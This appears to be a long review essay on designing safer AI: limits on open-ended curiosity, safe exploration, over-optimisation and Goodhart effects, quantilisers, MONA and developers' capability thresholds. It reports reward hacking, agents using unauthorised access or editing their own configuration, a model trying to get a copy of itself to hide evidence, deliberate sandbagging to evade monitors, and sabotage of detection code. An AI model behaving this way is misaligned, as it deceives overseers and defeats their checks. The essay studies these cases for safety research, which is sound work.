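Some researchers want systems whose search for novelty never ends. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of an observer who has watched the system until time t and predicts the product made at time T.

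- **Novel:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T), so something harder to predict is always on its way.
- **Learnable:** ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T, so watching for longer improves the prediction.

A television showing static isn't open-ended, because to someone who knows the statistics of the static, later pictures are never harder to predict. AlphaGo, which learned by playing against itself, is open-ended within the game of Go. It kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, and people improved by studying those strategies.

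Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman general intelligence must be open-ended. People accumulate knowledge by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the results, and a fixed body of text rarely records that process in full. To go beyond human knowledge, a system would therefore have to run the process itself. This argument is plausible for discovery as a whole, but it doesn't follow that every system involved must seek novelty. A frozen model without a curiosity reward could work with scientists who choose the questions, and the model and scientists together could still be open-ended.

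Hughes and colleagues also call open-ended search an "ambitiously aggressive form of exploration" and want researchers to work on its safety and its abilities at the same time. They admit that nobody yet knows how to steer such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* why open-ended search is hard to steer. The designers want, for example, useful and harmless intelligence, but the search rewards something else that they hope will lead to it, and the agents it produces may acquire goals different from both. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, which led to human intelligence but also to people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what is good in human life depends on this departure from what evolution rewarded, so they do not regard every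 such departure as a failure. But the example is reassuring only if the new goals are good, and evolution, unlike AI development, had no operators who needed to stay in control.

The definition of novelty also creates a problem for testing. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that if a system's later products are always harder to predict, tests of its current products are a poor guide to future ones. Checking every product would also take too long. They note that FunSearch, a program that searches for new algorithms, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. A person who spent one minute checking each iteration would need more than eight years of full-time work.

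Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an unavoidable trade-off in which improving any two worsens the third. They illustrate this claim but don't prove it. Better automatic checks might improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

The examples Sheth and colleagues give from current systems are weaker evidence about curiosity. One agent built with the OpenClaw software reportedly deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. Another added instructions to its own configuration file every night, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither agent is reported to have been seeking novelty. These failures concern memory and self-modification, which other items on the list cover. The Darwin Gödel Machine, with its growing archive of variants, is closer to the open-ended search that Sheth and colleagues fear.

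### Curiosity in language models

Language models have the same difficulty as the agent in the maze. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that training on reasoning problems usually rewards only the final answer, so a model may have to find a long and rare sequence of correct steps before it can learn anything. The survey lists rewards for novelty as one of five remedies. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites 14 recent studies that encourage exploration, one of which uses a curiosity reward first developed for games.

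The new methods mostly differ in what counts as novel. *ExTra* (2026) measures how much an answer differs in meaning from others. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) can add a bonus, weighted at 0.1, for answers that produce unusual signals inside the model. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards whole sets of answers for accuracy and for using different strategies, and reports that its models generalise better.

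The bonus doesn't always help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent that searched for documents received an extra 0.1 if it retrieved a combination that no other attempt in the same batch had found. An agent trained only on right answers expanded its abilities more. The comparison is imperfect because a hardware conflict stopped training for the agent with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps.

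*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) presents the most interesting design for safety. The design gives a novelty bonus only to answers that an automatic checker has marked as correct. A developer could likewise withhold the bonus from any action that breaks a safety limit. This would remove the incentive to cause a disaster for its novelty, provided that the checker detects the disaster.

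All these methods explore by writing text or searching documents during training, where a failed proof does no damage. Exploration is more dangerous when an agent can run code on other people's computers or spend money. An agent also has reason to look for information without a curiosity bonus, because information is useful for almost any task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used their unauthorised internet access to read about their own test, which an agent has reason to do whenever understanding the test better might raise its score. Developers who leave out the bonus therefore remove only one motive for exploration.

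### When looking for information is safer

In some situations a lack of curiosity is dangerous. Suppose a cleaning robot finds a box of old papers. There is a 90% chance that the owner wants them gone and a 10% chance that they are irreplaceable. Clearing away rubbish has a value of 1, destroying irreplaceable papers has a value of −100, and asking the owner has a value of −0.1. If the robot throws the box away without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. If it leaves the box, the value is 0. If it asks and follows the answer, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

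A robot that was certain the papers were rubbish would assign a value of 1 to throwing them away and 0.9 to asking, so it wouldn't ask. The safer robot is uncertain about what its owner wants and can easily find out. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a practical system based on a related idea, an agent that looks up information when it is uncertain how to use an unfamiliar phone app.

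A system that never explores also keeps its mistakes. If a delivery robot meets a traffic jam the first time it takes the shorter road, it may use the longer one for years. A system that is wrong about what people want can likewise keep doing something unwanted without ever receiving the evidence that would correct it.

How a system seeks information still matters, because it could learn what people value by asking them or by taking things away to see who complains. The sixth item therefore makes most sense as a ban on rewarding novelty for its own sake in systems whose actions have lasting effects. A ban on all information-seeking would also stop the cleaning robot from asking its question.

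### Exploring with less risk

Developers can let a system make its mistakes in a simulation, as they do with driving software. This works only as far as the simulation resembles the world, and designers are most likely to leave out the rare events that matter most. Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to raising children. Parents try to provide surroundings where a child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

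Another option is for a mentor to do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. It sometimes lets a mentor choose instead, more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the share of steps it hands to the mentor falls to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn.

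In an experiment, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps to the mentor. On average over 20 runs, it scored higher than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

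The proof doesn't show that Mentee is safe overall. Mentee can still enter a trap while acting on mistaken beliefs, and the mentor has to be trustworthy. A human mentor can also be too slow for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour.

A third approach is pessimism about the unknown. A pessimistic agent considers every model of the world that fits its evidence reasonably well and chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose that in all five of its models a familiar action gives a reward of 0.6, while an unfamiliar one gives 1 in four models and 0 in the fifth, where it destroys the agent. If the models are equally likely, the unfamiliar action has the higher average reward, 0.8, so an ordinary agent would take it. The pessimistic agent takes the familiar action because its worst case is 0.6 rather than 0.

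The agent's caution depends on which models it counts as reasonable. If it includes too many, every action has a terrible worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If it leaves out the true model, its caution may not help. A pessimistic agent can also miss a better option forever, because it never gathers the evidence that would correct its low estimate of that option. Some of the methods that Cohen and colleagues list deal with this by having the agent ask for help when a very low reward is likely. Even then, pessimism limits only which risks the agent takes, and in familiar situations the agent may still pursue a badly chosen goal as hard as it can.

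## Is a system safer if it does not try to maximise anything?

An agent that is cautious about the unknown takes fewer risks, but it may still pursue its goal as hard as it can. The seventh item on the list of eight limits this by ruling out systems that maximise or minimise anything. A maximiser picks the option that scores highest by its measure, which would be ideal if the measure captured everything people care about. The case against maximising is that the measure is nearly always a proxy, and strong optimisation leads to options that the proxy scores too highly.

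### When a better score means a worse result

Suppose a system scores possible plans and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value plus an error, and both vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A high score then comes partly from real value and partly from a positive error, so the winning plan is on average worth half its score. Suppose also that one plan in 1,000 is a loophole, with a score of 10 and a true value of −20.

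| Plans compared | True value of the winner if there is no loophole | Chance of at least one loophole | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 9.5% | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −11.8 |

If the scores contain only ordinary errors, a longer search still gives better results, though not as good as the scores suggest. With the loopholes, a longer search gives worse results, because they hardly matter in a short search but a long search usually finds one.

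This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses four versions of it. The ordinary errors in the example are the "regressional" version. In the "extremal" version, the proxy works for familiar cases but fails for extreme ones. For instance, longer answers may be better up to a point, and a system that has learned this may write far too much. In the "causal" version, length and quality go together only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer doesn't improve it. In the "adversarial" version, the system deliberately manipulates the proxy.

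### How far developers can push a score

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimise a language model against it. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

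They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started. With d as its square root, the true reward R followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest score. The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, real quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, the small reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

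Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early. These were GPT-3 models, which were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, although another simple curve fits about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain over the original system is at most

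σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons people have made, p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread in quality between answers. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the data support a gain of at most 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise that to only 4.7σ. A developer who increases K faster than the logarithm of M therefore risks over-optimisation. A curve of this form fitted the experimental results closely, although a large reward model again stood in for people.

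### From a bad answer to a catastrophe

The worst result in these experiments was a poor answer. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference points to distinguish a mistake from a disaster. The first is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The second is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences, such as a random arrangement of the world. If the first is 100 and the second is 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might lower the value to 99.9, while an agent that lowers it to 20 has removed four-fifths of the value people would have had without it.

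In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers ask when optimisation leads that far. They consider agents that receive a fixed reward for outcomes, whatever actions produced them. Their theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that the reward must contain to be safe:

bits needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D depends on how much worse things get when the agent optimises an unrelated reward. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and optimising an unrelated reward yields about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 4 billion bits. This number is so large because the agent can't reach most of the outcomes that people have marked as safe, so the reward must also rank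 a huge number of alternatives correctly.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout dislikes nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays enormous, but they assume that an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. If an agent can often reach only some of the outcomes in a group, the requirement shrinks. The theorem explains well how a competent agent could be more dangerous than a clumsy one, but it is of little use for estimating how likely that is.

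Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for reducing power cuts and passing safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get any change accepted. The researchers also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: even with very little information about preferences, some proxy improves on doing nothing useful, provided the optimisation is weak enough.

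### Does maximising lead to power-seeking?

A second argument against maximisers, which doesn't depend on odd loopholes, is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and no risk of being switched off. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), the scope of the goal matters. A robot that fetches coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, but a system with large, long-term goals has reason to gain resources on the same scale.

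Reward itself can provide such a goal. If an agent maximises its reward over a long future, its best plan may be to take control of whatever supplies the reward and stop people from interfering, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. Careful task design can't fully remove this option, because a powerful enough agent could always override the procedure people use to judge the task.

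Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the general argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose among three others. If each state gets a random reward, the best state will be one of those three for 75% of possible goals, and a far-sighted agent with any of those goals will keep running. The paper's theorems generalise this kind of symmetry.

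The original theorems on power-seeking assume perfectly optimal behaviour and goals spread evenly over the possibilities, whereas training doesn't pick goals at random. Later theorems cover some imperfect agents and some learned goals. Even an optimal agent doesn't always seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a counterexample in which one position has more power than another, with an average value of 3/4 across random goals compared with 2/3, yet moving to the less powerful position is optimal for two-thirds of the goals.

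The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that some power is useful for many goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he argues that the case for existential risk needs a much stronger claim, which neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish. An agent that prefers to keep running is very different from one that tries to disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the instrumental convergence argument, but concludes that it is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. On that view, we can learn little from today's systems about the cases that matter most, and preventing a system from getting such a chance may work as well as changing its goals.

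### Aiming for enough

The simplest alternative to a maximiser is a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest something similar, a goal with an upper limit.

Suppose a system must make at least 100 paper clips and accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. It could order wire and run a machine, with a 99% chance, or seize a factory and guard it, with a 99.99% chance. Both plans pass, so the system's choice depends on something the designers didn't specify, such as the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with the simplest plans, it will probably be harmless, but the safety then comes from the search order rather than the threshold.

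A limited goal doesn't help if the system maximises the probability of reaching it. Such a system would choose the factory for the extra 0.99 percentage points of probability, and might keep counting its paper clips forever in case it had miscounted.

### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise alternative, the quantiliser, in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a maximiser that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a competent trader might take. It ranks the actions by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

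Everything in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and everything else drops out. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely, so the average harm is at most 1/q times the harm in the base distribution, however badly the designers chose the score. If people would take a disastrous action once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantiliser takes one with a probability of at most

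10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one disaster is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1. That bound is far too high for a catastrophe, so a quantiliser needs a very safe base distribution, a large q or few actions.

In the earlier example with loopholes, a maximiser that could search every plan would always choose a loophole and get −20. A quantiliser with q at 0.01 would choose one 10% of the time and get about −0.3 on average. With q at 0.1, it would choose one 1% of the time and get about 1.0 on average, better than any search in the table.

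A limit on KL divergence is a weaker safeguard than this guarantee because it restricts the average change in behaviour, not the change in each action's probability. A system could raise the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in ten with a KL divergence of only about 1.1. The quantiliser with q at 0.01 can have a KL divergence of up to 4.6, but it can't raise that probability above one in 10,000. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since no answer becomes more than n times as likely, but it gives little protection if developers choose among 60,000 answers.

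The figure of 0.1 depends on the base rate staying at one in a million whatever the system has already done. If a harmful plan consists of three unusual steps and the quantiliser chooses each step separately, the whole sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. Having the quantiliser choose complete plans avoids this, but people then have to understand the base distribution over long plans.

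The base distribution also limits what the system can achieve. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model that imitates a good person. A single sample from it is unlikely to lead to a world takeover, but equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because a random good person would do neither. Describing the person as unusually capable gives better answers but makes the distribution less familiar.

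Another criticism is that a quantiliser is just a maximiser with a limited output. This seems true, but the limit is the source of the safety. Choosing from the top 1% is roughly equivalent to letting a maximiser send a message of 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), which can select a good human plan but is too short to describe a new one. Over 1,000 separately chosen actions, however, the messages total 6,600 bits, which may be enough to describe a new plan.

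A proponent of risk-averse AI, writing in Forethought's newsletter, says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. The newsletter's proposal is to give a system diminishing returns from success, so that it prefers a small, certain gain to a gamble on a vast one. Such a system still maximises, but it has less reason to gamble on a takeover.

### Penalties for changing too much

Developers could also let a system optimise but charge it for side effects. Turner's thesis introduces attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent a list of side goals and penalises actions that change its ability to achieve them:

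reward = task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ measures how well the agent could achieve side goal i after acting or after doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an action earns 1 but changes the values for two side goals from 5 to 9 and from 5 to 4. The average change is 2.5, so with λ at 0.5 the agent gets 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. A gentler action that earns 0.8 and changes each value by 0.2 gets 0.7. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because it is meant to stop the agent both from collecting power and from breaking things.

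The method produced cautious behaviour in grid worlds and in simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, a system of cells that grow and die by simple rules. Outside a simulation, the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If a driving system does nothing at 100 kilometres an hour, the car crashes, so the penalty could favour a crash over braking. The agent might also avoid the penalty by building a helper to make the large changes for it. A penalty strong enough to prevent every large change would also stop a system from curing a common disease.

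### Shorter horizons

Many of the worst plans take several steps, which gives developers another way to weaken optimisation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training a system only on the immediate reward for each step. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An overseer who thinks ahead adds a reward for steps that look useful later, so the system can still carry out long tasks:

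reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards a step for its later consequences, so it can reinforce strategies that no overseer understands. In MONA, the long-term planning has to come from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

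In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from the summaries. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model with ordinary training hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

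The last setting was a grid world in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box falling. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this contrast and stresses that neither half of the method is enough alone, because a short-sighted agent can exploit an immediate reward and a far-sighted one can work to influence its overseer's future approval.

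Approval must be based on a judgement about the step itself, not on its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen model completed the task, the hidden signals about nationality came back. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as copying the expected test answers into the code or manipulating the overseer's current approval. It also excludes good strategies that people don't understand. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's models, which they think developers can still monitor.

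Cohen and colleagues describe a stricter design, BoMAI, which runs in a sealed room with a human operator. The argument for its safety has four steps:

1. The system chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has received all its reward for that episode.
4. Changing the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it is maximising.

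BoMAI still maximises reward, but only within limits that make power over the world useless to it. Like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as a human mentor. The safety result holds only once the system has learned that outside events don't affect its reward, and it relies on an assumption about which models of the world the system prefers. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world many times over, so nobody can build it as described. The operator carries its answers out of the room, and those answers could do harm that the system had no reason to seek or avoid.

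### Predicting instead of acting

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" goes further and removes the goal. It has two parts, one that produces theories to explain data and another that uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and his co-authors argue that more computing power should bring these estimates closer to the correct ones, whereas it makes a maximiser better at finding loopholes. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

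It is hard to keep a predictor free of goals. Training still minimises prediction error, which could reward the self-fulfilling forecasts that counterfactual oracles are meant to prevent. People can also turn a predictor into an agent by adding a short program that queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action. The design's safety therefore depends on nobody adding such a program.

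### What current systems do

Anyone who trains a capable model on scores now has to deal with reward hacking. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal secret tests, and extracted source code that described the expected answer.

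| How METR counted the cheating | Task length at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement and notes that task wording can affect how often a model cheats. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that the model cheated on tasks and invented research results. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that cheated less might be better behaved, or might only be better at hiding it. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

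Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to reason about deceiving its developers and to cooperate with imaginary criminals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. This resembles emergent misalignment from narrow data, but here the bad examples came from the model's own successful attempts. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the other misbehaviour came from what the model learned about its own conduct, not from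 optimisation alone.

Some models also drift towards maximising without any further training. Pihlakas and Kuriakose, in *BioBlue* (2025), gave language models long simulated tasks that required balance, such as keeping a quantity near a target or serving two goals at once. The models often did well at first, then began to increase one quantity without limit and ignore the rest. They seldom recovered once this had started, though some runs succeeded to the end. The simulations were very simple. The models may just have been continuing a pattern in their own earlier actions, but an operator would still face the same runaway behaviour.

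### Do language models maximise anything?

Training a system by optimisation doesn't necessarily make it an optimiser. Pretraining adjusts weights to reduce prediction error, but the finished model doesn't compare possible sentences by how much error each would have caused. Turner, whose own theorems concern optimal agents, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. Training may therefore produce a set of habits that scored well, without any representation of the score. Hägele and colleagues found that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to follow it reliably, which is also evidence against seeing them as single-minded maximisers.

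The opposing argument is that habits become inefficient when tasks vary. A model trained on thousands of different problems, each with its own checker, may do best by learning to work out what each checker accepts. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face studied how their test was graded. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their score in text games took the most power-seeking actions.

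Researchers could test whether a model pursues a score or follows fixed habits by changing the score during a task. Only a model that pursues the score would adapt to the change. Present systems probably do some of both, and probably pursue the score more after heavy reinforcement learning. For safety, the behaviour of the whole system matters more than what happens inside the model. A model that only imitates people becomes part of a strong optimiser if a program takes 60,000 of its answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

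### Could a mild system build a maximiser?

Building a maximiser may be an easy way to reach almost any target. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, so if it needs 100 paper clips, it could write a program that makes as many as possible. It has no reason to prefer this plan to other adequate ones, or to avoid it.

Quantilisation only partly addresses the risk that a system will build a dangerous maximiser. If people in the base distribution would build one once in a million times, a quantiliser would do so at most 1/q times as often. But engineers often build optimisers, so a quantiliser that imitates engineers will build them too, and the bound then helps only if nearly all the optimisers people build are harmless. MONA removes the incentive to build a maximiser for the sake of later reward, but the overseer could still approve a plan to build one without understanding what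 it would do. An impact penalty might count the new system as a gain in power, unless the agent arranged for it to serve someone else.

A company can also turn its mild system into a maximiser by increasing n, shrinking q, lengthening the horizon or reducing the penalty. Each change usually improves the measured results at first. In the example with loopholes, if a developer went from 10 plans to 100, the average score would rise while the average true value fell below zero, and more than nine trials in ten would still show no sign of a problem.

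## How limited must a system be to rule out mass harm by its users?

A system that does not maximise anything can still help someone make a weapon. The eighth item on the list addresses this by requiring that a system not be capable enough for people to cause a catastrophe with it. The other items restrict a system's size, data, goals or ability to change. This one restricts only what people can achieve with the finished system, so developers cannot use it as a guide to building one. They have to test whether a system meets the requirement, and they may misjudge the result.

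The safe level of capability also changes as the world does. A model that can find a certain kind of software flaw is dangerous while most computers have that flaw, but much less dangerous once their owners have fixed it.

### What a system adds to the danger

Some people could do great harm without any help from AI. The usual measure is therefore added risk, which is what a system enables beyond what people can already do with search engines, books and older software. For one kind of attack, counted in expected successes, it is

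added risk = N₁p₁ − N₀p₀

N is the number of people who try to cause mass harm, and p is the chance that each succeeds. N₀ and p₀ are the values without the system, and N₁ and p₁ are the values with it. To take invented figures, suppose that 1,000 people would try anyway and that the system raises each one's chance from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Expected successes rise from 2 to 3. If the system also encourages another 1,000 people to try, with the same chance of success, expected successes rise from 2 to 6. Experiments that recruit people and give them a task would miss the effect of these extra attempts, because they measure p but not N.

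The choice of baseline also matters. If five successive models each raise the chance of success by 20% over the model before, no single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.5. Comparing every model with the internet before AI shows the cumulative increase.

To apply the definition, developers first need a threat model, an account of who might do what with the system. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes how the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

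The next step is to test for those abilities, usually with harmless stand-ins. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two such tests that OpenAI reported for its GPT-6.2 models. In one, which uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, the model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. In the other, it works through a simulated laboratory project on three benign organisms.

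Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, for instance by giving it tools and switching off its refusals, because people who misuse it will have far longer to try. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 7 developers whose policies cover this, compared with 12 whose policies cover accountability. The model may also deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

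OpenAI's general biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and did worse on them. This is a guess, and the results may differ simply because the two organisations used different tests.

Finally, users can make a released model more capable with new tools and specialised data, so developers need to leave a margin and act before a model reaches the dangerous level.

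### The developers' lines

Three leading developers have published thresholds for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards.

| Developer | Level | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model could make existing routes to severe harm easier |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model could open up new routes to severe harm |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
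| Anthropic | CB-2 | The model could do the equivalent for novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | The model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards |

The first two definitions come from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The wording of CB-1 follows *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of how Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind sets levels for misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In April 2026 it added another type of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

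The levels are hard to compare despite their similar names, because CB-1 specifies who receives the help, while OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is about what a model can do alone. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

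The companies also revise their own risk thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework has had four versions since May 2024, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company has changed its threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but in November it still rated GPT-6.2 by the old levels.

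OpenAI's ratings of its models have risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. That model could find flaws and write parts of an attack but could not carry out a whole attack alone. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model rated Critical for cybersecurity. Both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, are also rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

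Anthropic places Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and judged that its newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes some of the evidence. Participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on scenarios about rare earths and about viruses that infect bacteria, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

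thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. The question matters because a developer that hasn't named a number in advance can always decide that the latest one is not high enough.

A developer can still sell a model that crosses one of these thresholds if it thinks its safeguards are sufficient. The eighth item is stricter because it requires the ability to be absent. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic no longer meet it, according to their developers' own ratings.

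### A trial with novices

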